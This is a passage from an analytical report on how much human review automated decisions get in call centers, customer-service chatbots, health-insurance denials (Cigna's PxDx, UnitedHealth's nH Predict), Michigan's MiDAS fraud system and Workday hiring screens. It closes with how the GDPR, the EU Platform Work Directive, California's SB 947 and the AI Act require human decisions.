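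Only about 5% of the workforce answered the survey, through links the union sent out, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. The study also can't establish that discipline caused the stress. The differences between employers are still informative. At the two least stressful companies, about a third of respondents reported very high stress, compared with over 60% at most of the others. The less stressful employers gave more training and used monitoring more for development. The same union represented all the respondents, so its presence alone can't explain the gap.

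Dencik and colleagues' 34 interviews in Britain and Greece, from 2022 and early 2023, help explain how a score leads to a penalty. At Teleperformance in Greece, bonuses depended on automatically collected statistics and two evaluations a week, and managers ranked workers in league tables. A BT worker described an older colleague who was slow because he listened to customers before starting on the paperwork, and who was eventually "managed out" by the company.

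The interviewees mostly blamed managers. Some supervisors were lenient, while others chose which statistics to enforce and changed their minds from month to month. One BT worker had heard from someone senior in human resources that managers who want to get rid of a person will find something in the system to use against them. That is hearsay, but it fits O'Brady's account of transcripts and the AIM-WORK finding that call centers make unusually heavy use of benchmarks but not of automatic shift cancellation.

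The supervisor in the warehouse example might protect a picker from the software's mistake, but a call-center supervisor may use accurate software to justify a decision already made. Requiring a person to approve each penalty would do little to prevent this, because a person is already making the decision. The worker needs someone other than the supervisor to appeal to, and access to the recording and to colleagues' results.

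Few workers seem sure they have that. In the United States, workers without a union have no right to information about the software, according to Virginia Doellgast, quoted in Portside. Some CWA contracts limit the use of monitoring for discipline. But in a 2025 survey of 56 CWA members for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), only 35% knew of any contract provision on automated management or surveillance. With so small a sample, the true share could easily be 12 points higher or lower, and some members may have protections they don't know about.

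### What a bot may decide alone

A customer-service bot might only quote company policy, or it might also pay refunds, change accounts and settle complaints. Companies limit what it can do, much as they limit what their employees can do. In Doellgast and O'Brady's survey, 34% of workers had little or no discretion to adjust a price or issue a credit.

A retailer might let its bot refund up to $50, change a delivery address once the customer has logged in, and record complaints for a person to decide. The amount of money involved doesn't always show how risky a request is. Changing the phone number on a bank account moves no money, but it can let a thief take over the account.

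A spending limit also only stops the bot from paying too much. A bot that can't pay more than $50 can still wrongly tell a customer that they aren't entitled to $600. To protect customers, the retailer would need to have a person decide any large claim that the bot would turn down.

Companies commonly transfer a case to a person when the customer asks for one, when the request exceeds a limit or when the bot can't find an answer. None of these conditions catches a wrong answer that the bot states confidently and the customer believes. A person reviews that answer only if the customer comes to suspect a mistake and persists. O'Brady says companies are making it harder to reach a live representative because they want to cut labor. A low transfer rate could therefore mean that the bot answers well or that customers have trouble reaching a person.

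### A wrong answer from Air Canada

The best-known dispute over a customer-service chatbot's answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to Air Canada's chatbot, customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, but according to the page it linked to, the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of about $1,640 and applied for the lower fare within a week.

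Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal also found that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another.

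The chatbot gave wrong advice, but an employee refused the refund. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot, and a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline still didn't pay the refund and offered a $200 coupon instead. Recourse within the company failed because nobody with the authority to correct the mistake was willing to do so.

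Moffatt waited 15 months for the ruling and received $812.02, including $650.88 for the overpayment. Apart from staff time, refusing the claim cost Air Canada only $161 more than paying it at the start. With those figures, a company that refuses every such claim saves money if more than a fifth of the customers give up. A small-claims ruling makes the company liable, but most of the cost of wrong answers may still fall on customers who don't pursue their claims.

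A repeated wrong answer is easy to find. If 2% of a bot's replies about refunds are wrong, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. Correcting the bot's instructions can then protect every later customer. Sample checks therefore suit bots better than warnings to workers, where each case may have a different cause, such as a broken lift. As in the warehouse, sample checks come too late for people already affected, unless the company goes back and pays them.

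### Why Klarna and Commonwealth Bank changed course

The Swedish payments company Klarna became a leading example of automated customer service. It said its AI handled two-thirds of customer conversations within a month of its introduction and did the work of 700 employees (TechSpot). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again because the AI approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*).

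This is unusually direct evidence that a company handed work to AI to save money and got worse results. But the reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. Heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that several thousand people had continued to work in Klarna's customer service throughout. The company hoped its new remote employees would eventually replace outsourced workers, so many of them would take over work that people were already doing. *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski clarified the comments days later and that Klarna wasn't backing away from AI. Klarna's main promise was that customers could always reach a person.

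Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course under union pressure. In July 2025 it announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them because of a new voice bot on its customer-inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Workers said calls were rising. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the bank was offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to share the call figures.

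In August the bank apologized and let the 45 workers stay. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union said management hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts about saving 45 jobs. Even if each call took up 20 minutes of paid time, the calls would fill only about 18 full-time jobs of 38 hours a week. To fill 45, each call would have to take up 51 minutes. The bank may have expected the bot to improve, or some of the jobs may have been part-time, but the union could have challenged the estimate earlier if it had seen the data.

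Klarna changed course after its chief executive concluded that service had suffered, and the bank did so after a union disputed the workload. Neither company said it had acted because a reviewer found wrong decisions in a sample of the bot's conversations. The US National Eating Disorders Association shut down a chatbot that, according to Salaam, had replaced its newly unionized helpline workers. Salaam says the shutdown came after members of the public exposed inappropriate responses on social media. By then, vulnerable people could already have received bad advice.

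### Shrinking worldwide, growing in the Philippines

These reversals haven't stopped the overall decline in jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call-center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after never doing so between 2009 and 2024. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-center employment has stalled or fallen since ChatGPT's release, while other white-collar work has kept growing.

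In the Philippines, by contrast, contact-center and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association, as The Straits Times reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Employment in the sector nearly doubled from 2016 to 2025, reaching 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, so the 2025 increase was about 3%. Sellers's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry* still described the sector as growing in August 2026.

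Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total includes business-process work such as bookkeeping, and one country can gain jobs while the world loses them, particularly if companies are moving work there. AI may encourage such moves. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labor more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly".

Higher productivity can reduce or increase employment. If workers handle 14% more queries an hour, a company needs about 12% fewer hours for the same number of queries. Employment grows only if the lower cost increases queries by more than 14%, or if the company wins work from elsewhere.

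### Does cheap offshore labor delay automation or check it?

Low wages should delay the replacement of call-center workers, just as they weaken the case for a warehouse robot. A decline that started in high-income countries fits this prediction. So does the Philippine interview experiment, in which the most expensive version of the AI never paid for itself at local wages. But the decline would look similar if companies had moved jobs abroad, and Revelio Labs' data don't separate the two explanations. The delay may also be short. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, says AI agents could cut customer-support costs by 25–50%.

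Offshore workers could also make human review cheap. The Philippine call-center jobs in that experiment paid at most $435 a month, or about $2.50 an hour for full-time work. At that rate, ten minutes of review would cost 42 cents in wages. In the earlier example, reviewing the dismissal of an easily replaced contractor was worth $2 to the company, so an offshore reviewer who caught as many errors as that example assumed would be worth paying even if overheads tripled the cost. For a company that already employs thousands of people at such wages, cost is a weak reason not to check a bot's refusals or a worker's disputed score.

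The evidence so far suggests that people mostly take over what bots can't handle. O'Brady says that AI deals with simple requests and leaves workers with complicated calls from angrier customers. This provides some oversight, since a worker who takes over a call may discover that the bot was wrong. But workers never hear from customers who believed the bot and hung up, and they may lack the authority to issue refunds.

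Outsourcing can also shift checking back to better-paid staff. In Doellgast and O'Brady's survey, 81% of workers dealt with errors or misconduct by outside call-center companies at least several times a week. This unplanned work for the company's own employees may offset some of the savings from cheap labor.

### Customers and workers who can leave

Evidence from call centers supports the claim that algorithmic management reaches low-paid work early more strongly than the claim that AI replaces low-paid workers first. Companies were timing and monitoring call-center workers long before generative AI, but job losses began where wages were higher. Klarna's admission supports the view that labor cost is a reason for handing work to AI. The evidence on oversight is harder to interpret because a supervisor often decides whether a score leads to a penalty, and the supervisor may be the problem.

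Callers can put pressure on a company in ways that scored workers often can't. The company loses revenue when customers leave, and public complaints can embarrass it. But this pressure depends on callers having an alternative, and people who call a government helpline about their health insurance don't have one. The American contractor Maximus runs such helplines and, according to Salaam, also uses AI to monitor its workers' calls.

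Workers can quit too, and replacing them costs money. Among Doellgast and O'Brady's respondents, 44% of those with very high stress planned to look for another job, compared with 8% of those with low stress. But the company learns little from a resignation about whether its scores were wrong, and leaving is becoming less attractive. Revelio Labs found that half of the call-center workers who change jobs in the middle-income countries it studied move to other customer-service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

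## Lightly reviewed decisions where the decision-maker was well paid

Low pay and weak recourse often occur together in warehouses and call centers, so it is hard to tell which explains light review. Health insurance helps separate the two because the doctors who decide whether an insurer pays for treatment earn far more than a warehouse supervisor, and their decisions affect patients of all incomes. If review were light only where pay is low, these decisions should be reviewed carefully.

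### Signing denials in batches

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The news organization ProPublica investigated it with The Capitol Forum. According to their reporting and Cigna's own description, it works like this:

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary.
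2. After treating a patient, a doctor's office sends Cigna a claim with codes for the treatment and the diagnosis.
3. Software compares the codes with the list and pays the claim if they match.
4. If they don't match, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, in a batch of up to 50. The director signs the denials electronically.

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. The denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At ten minutes per claim, they would have taken 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 145 doctors over those two months.

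Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. Patients have already been treated by then, and Cigna says most of them pay nothing extra after a denial. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* summarizes the company's position as "individual review" by a physician, which is hard to reconcile with 1.2 seconds per claim. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

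Cigna also says that PxDx uses no AI or algorithms. The system applies fixed rules rather than a trained model, but matching against a list is still an algorithm.

The main disagreement is about what a mismatch means. If it is a billing error, a doctor has little to examine and the office can resubmit the claim with the right code, but somebody should open the file if it is a judgment that the patient didn't need the test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which the patient could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The codes had left out the reason for the test, much as the scanner data in the warehouse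 example left out the broken lift.

### Why the insurer stopped paying without looking

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that before the system existed, Cigna paid many cheap claims without careful review because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way, with review by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars.

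Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost $200 per denial, the reviews would have cost $3.6 million, more than the expected saving.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the cost of review shaped an automated system, and the expensive labor was doctors' time. That cost gave Cigna a reason not to examine cheap claims, but it doesn't explain why Cigna went from paying them all to denying some. Denying them was more profitable because so few patients object. Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

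In the earlier rule for when checking pays, a mistake cost the company something. A wrongful denial can instead save the payer money. Suppose 100 patients each have a valid $350 claim denied, five appeal and win, and each appeal costs $300 to handle. The payer keeps $33,250 from the other 95 and spends $1,500 on the appeals, so it comes out $31,750 ahead. Wrongful denials would start to cost it money only if at least 54 of the 100 appealed. (This leaves out lawsuits, fines and lost customers.)

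Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers who pay for their staff's health care, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. That weakens the case for a direct profit motive, but it doesn't give anyone in the process a strong reason to look for wrongful denials, because the client saves money and the patient or the doctor's office bears the cost.

### A predicted length of stay

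Plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth, another large insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to refuse to pay for care. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

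Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken a leg and an ankle, received about 19 days of covered rehabilitation. When the coverage ended, his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Potter reports that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgment, and if it applied to an average, they could extend one stay only by shortening others. Either way, a reviewer could have had plenty of time and good information but little authority to disagree with the prediction.

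UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, calling this a "faulty premise," according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The company's insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide, and the remaining claims in the lawsuit are about whether it broke that promise. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in issuing notices that end coverage, but that number doesn't show how freely those employees could decide.

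The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suggestive, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as software, and a higher denial rate doesn't show who made the decisions.

### The lawsuits and state rules in 2026

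No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on staff incentives, the work of its AI Review Board and the savings it expected from naviHealth. The documents could show whether the company weighed the cost of human review. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota moved a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to September. By August, the two sides were arguing over damages and whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

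The PxDx case is at a similar stage. Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge threw out some claims but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, the parties proposed taking until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

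ProPublica notes that many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with the state's rules. A doctor's signature took 1.2 seconds, but these review requirements may have made it more valuable to Cigna than that time suggests. The insurance broker NFP reports that several state legislatures are considering bills on the use of AI in coverage decisions. A law that covers only AI could miss PxDx, depending on its definitions.

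### How often patients appeal

Potter says the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of the denials and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. At that rate, patients would have appealed about two of every 1,000 denials, so the 90% figure doesn't show how many of the other 998 were wrong, though people often quote it as the software's error rate.

Broader figures for Medicare Advantage cover all denials, whether or not software prepared them. These private plans provide Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people 65 and over, and doctors must get the insurer's approval before providing many services. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organization KFF, counted 4.1 million full or partial denials that year. Patients or their doctors appealed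 11.5% of them, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, or about 93 reversals per 1,000 denials.

Appeals were much rarer for the plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks. Customers appealed around 0.3% of those denials, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed, so appeals reversed only about one denial in 1,000. These claims came after treatment, when the patient had less to gain from a quick appeal, and only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity.

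The trade group AHIP says most denials result from problems such as incomplete or duplicate claims and services a plan doesn't cover, according to Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. UnitedHealthcare says it approves 98% of complete claims for eligible members. KFF points out that a successful appeal may mean only that the first request lacked a document.

A comparison of three insurance markets allows a rough test of whether patients' incomes matter. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, often through the same private companies. These figures for non-urgent requests in 2025 come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers only the largest insurers, so they aren't comparable with the 2024 figures:

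| Market | Requests denied | Appeals that succeeded | Automatic outside review if the insurer upholds a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% | No |

Medicaid patients had a smaller share of requests denied than people who bought their own plans, and more of them knew their appeal rights, so neither measure simply followed income. UnitedHealth denied 11% of requests in Medicaid, 17% in Medicare Advantage and 21% in its HealthCare.gov plans. In KFF's 2023 survey, 45% of Medicaid patients knew they could appeal to an outside body, compared with 34% of those with marketplace plans and 58% of those with Medicare.

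The largest difference in successful appeals coincides with a difference in the rules. A federal inspector general suggested that insurers may look harder at a first appeal when an independent reviewer will automatically see any denial they uphold. The three markets also differ in patients' ages and the treatments they need, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people review more carefully when someone else will check their work.

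### Fraud findings without a caseworker

A starker example is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's unemployment agency used to look for fraudulent benefit claims. It seems to have applied fixed rules rather than a trained model. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) dates the false accusations from October 2013 to August 2015. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims and that the state had designed it to run without human oversight. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions, which led automatically to large fines.

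The state auditor found in 2016 that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld, which Open Minds reports as an error rate of 92%. That rate covers only appealed findings, so, as with reopened driver accounts, it isn't the error rate for all cases. The University of Michigan (2024) gives a similar figure of 93%. The auditor also found that the agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so many had no fair chance to appeal.

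Reviewers' pay can't plausibly explain the lack of review. Spending half an hour on each of the 40,000 cases would have taken 20,000 hours and cost $800,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. Bridge Michigan puts the cost of the system at $52 million.

The state had other financial reasons to pursue fraud cases. Its revenue had fallen after the 2008 crisis, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan. Fraud findings bring in repayments and penalties, so a wrongful finding can appear in the accounts as a gain until someone contests it.

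People the system accused sued in 2015. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement seven years later. That is 25 times the assumed cost of review, but it averages only $500 for each of 40,000 people before legal fees. Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone the system wrongly accused could claim a share. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

### Rejected before an employer looks

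Automated hiring affects applicants for professional jobs as well as warehouse jobs. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that software from Workday, which many employers use to handle applications, screened him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). The lawsuit concerns AI that allegedly scores, sorts, ranks or screens applicants.

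In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of a group. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* describes the proposed group as people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". The group isn't limited by pay level.

Workday then argued that federal age law doesn't protect applicants from disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral harms one group more. HR Dive reports that the judge disagreed. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* cautions that the order of March 6, 2026, decided little, since a motion to dismiss tests only whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true. On June 22 the judge also let claims under California law proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California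 Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The latest ruling, reported on July 6 in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, denied Workday's request for an immediate appeal on the age-law question.

None of these rulings establishes that the software was biased or that recruiters ignored the people it ranked low. The case might end without establishing how much recruiters reviewed the software's recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports the judge's view that the effect on older applicants can be examined for the whole group, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations.

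### Which explanation fits best

| System | Former or usual decision-maker | People affected | Number of decisions | Ease of appeal | Review before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PxDx (fixed rules) | Well-paid doctors, though Cigna used to pay many of these claims without review | Patients of all incomes | Over 300,000 denials in two months | Possible, but Cigna expected 5% to appeal | 1.2 seconds on average; Cigna disputes this account |
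| nH Predict (AI) | Well-paid doctors, with other clinical staff | Mostly older patients of all incomes | Unknown | Possible, but allegedly 0.2% appealed | Disputed |
| MiDAS (fixed rules) | Caseworkers on moderate pay | People out of work, whatever they earned before | At least 20,000 false accusations in under two years | Hard, because of poor notice | None |
| Workday's screening (AI, as alleged) | Salaried recruiters | Applicants at all levels of pay | Unknown | Usually no formal appeal | Unknown; may vary by employer |

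The pay of the people affected doesn't explain the light review well. Only MiDAS mainly affected people with little current income, and some of them had probably earned good salaries before losing their jobs. Low pay among those affected may make weak review more likely, but PxDx shows that review can be weak without it.

The reviewer's pay partly explains the light review in PxDx, where a doctor's time could cost more than the claim was worth. It doesn't explain MiDAS, where reviewers would have cost much less but weren't asked to review anything. The number of decisions better explains why organizations automated in the first place. But a large number doesn't by itself rule out review, since the Philippine recruiters in the interview experiment kept the hiring decision despite having tens of thousands of applicants.

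The cost of a mistake to the organization seems to best explain which decisions get little review. A wrongful denial or fraud finding can bring in money, a shorter stay costs an insurer less, and an employer loses little by rejecting a good applicant when it has many others. Warehouse dismissals and deactivations also fit when replacements are easy to find. Programmers who let AI agents work with little supervision are an exception, because they usually have to fix the mistakes themselves. Ease of appeal is part of this explanation, since a mistake that nobody contests usually costs the organization nothing.

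Four cases can't confirm this explanation. Journalists and lawyers found them because review seemed to have failed, so the table contains no carefully reviewed system that makes many decisions and whose mistakes cost little. If such systems are common, the explanation is wrong, but these four cases would look the same either way.

Well-paid victims may also get more publicity because they are better at complaining. Van Terheyden, who pursued his $350 claim to an outside reviewer, was a doctor who knew how such decisions should be made. Suppose review is thin in 60 of 100 systems that judge low-paid people and in 20 of 100 that judge well-paid people. If the public learns about 5% of the thinly reviewed systems in the first group and 15% in the second, there will be three scandals in each. Pay would then seem to make no difference, even though thin review was three times as common for the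 low-paid.

Companies may already have better data. Cigna, for example, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled. Researchers could compare the time spent on each decision with the income of the person affected, the reviewer's pay and the harm a mistake would cause if insurers, employers and platforms gave them similar records for a random sample of decisions.

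## What changes when law or bargaining requires human review

Medicare Advantage patients win more of their appeals than people in the other two insurance markets, perhaps because an outside reviewer automatically sees any denial the insurer upholds. Laws on automated decisions at work allow a similar comparison. Couriers in Milan and Los Angeles do much the same job for low pay but have different rights to a human decision. If companies review their cases differently, low pay alone can't explain how much human review they get.

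### Europe: from "solely automated" to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

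A dismissal clearly counts as serious. An employer could argue that a picker's first warning doesn't, even though three warnings mean dismissal. The word "solely" also limits the ban to fully automated decisions, as Global Compliance News points out, so a warning falls outside the ban if a supervisor really examines it. The Amsterdam judges in the Uber case decided that a symbolic review isn't enough to avoid the ban.

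The Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers, drivers and others who find work through platforms. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that does comparable harm. A platform could no longer let software block a driver for suspected fraud and have a person review the decision later. It must also have enough staff for oversight, with the training and authority to override the software, and it can't punish them for doing so. At least every two years, it must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve their representatives.

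Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and for a contact person to discuss it with. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to answer.

On paper, this reverses the suspected link between low pay and weak oversight, because a courier has a stronger right to a human decision than a bank clerk, who is protected only by Article 22.

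But a directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has written it into national law. All but four member states missed the December 2, 2026 deadline for doing so, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

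Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, was still asking the government for a draft bill this fall. It also wanted food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support direct employment because German platforms often rely on subcontractors. A subcontracted courier's formal employer, like that of Amazon's van drivers, may be unable to change a score produced by another company's software.

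### California: a person must corroborate

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill in 2025. One objection was that it required employers to notify workers before using the software, which Newsom considered too burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026). Newsom signed the new version, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets these rules from July 1, 2027:

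1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
2. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision.
3. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
4. The employee must receive a written notice with the decision. It has to disclose the reliance on software, confirm that a person corroborated the output and name someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

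The second rule would do little to protect the picker with the broken lift, because the reviewer is allowed to corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. A supervisor could open the scanner log, confirm that it shows 71 items an hour and sign off. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill described the requirement as "independent corroboration", but the signed law makes outside evidence such as witness interviews optional. If the supervisor did ask about the lift, she would have good reason to call the output incomplete, and the company would have to drop the warning.

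The law also doesn't define "primarily". Fisher Phillips' *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace* raised the same problem with the vetoed bill, which didn't make clear when relying primarily on software becomes relying solely on it. Employers may now prefer to describe the software as one factor among several, because then they don't have to corroborate its output or notify the employee. But once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam because it didn't provide similar proof.

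The versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers narrowed it as it advanced. They replaced "worker" with "employee", removed deactivation from the main requirements and deleted a clause that would have let workers sue for damages. The law therefore probably doesn't cover drivers whom platforms treat as contractors. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce it, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

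California and the EU have nearly opposite gaps in coverage. California will require corroboration for warehouse employees but probably not for app drivers. The EU directive protects app drivers, but warehouse employees there have only Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Rules still to come

The EU's AI Act classifies many systems for hiring, evaluating and dismissing workers as high-risk. Employers who use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers before using the system on them. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026). The act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and a rule in a spreadsheet would fall outside its definition of AI.

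| Rule | Whom it protects | What a person must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a serious automated decision based on personal data | Take a real part in the decision, or step in on request under some exceptions | Since May 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | Decide on every suspension or account closure, and review other decisions on request | National laws due December 2, 2026; four countries on time |
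| SB 947 | Employees in California | Corroborate discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | From July 1, 2027 |
| AI Act | Workers and applicants affected by high-risk AI | Oversee the system, without approving each decision | From December 2027 |

The European Commission plans to cover ordinary employment in a Quality Jobs Act. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among its five subjects, and the Commission promised a proposal by the end of the year. It hadn't published one by December 1, according to the European Federation of Building and Woodworkers (EFBWW). A European Parliament committee had already asked for human oversight of all algorithmic management, including for self-employed people who work alone, as Inside Privacy reports in *European Parliament committee recommends Commission to propose EU directive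 on algorithmic management*.

### Does law explain the gap between America and Europe?

Of these four rules, only Article 22 has been in force long enough to have affected the survey results. In the survey behind *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, American managers were about 17 times as likely as managers in four European countries to report software that penalizes workers, a difference the OECD attributes to regulation.

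The pattern gives that explanation some support. Article 22 restricts sanctions more than rewards or the tracking of speed, and the gap is widest for sanctions. The gap is about five to one for tracking speed and six to one for rewards. But six to one is very large for something Article 22 hardly restricts, so there must be other causes.

The Japanese results also count against this explanation. Japan has no close equivalent to Article 22, yet only 1% of Japanese firms in the survey used software to sanction workers, a smaller share than in Europe. Japan and the four European countries all require employers to have a good reason for dismissing someone, while most American employers need no reason. A company that may have to defend a dismissal before a judge has an incentive to review it first, whether or not software was involved. If this explains the difference, recourse does affect oversight,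 but more through ordinary dismissal law than through rules on automation.

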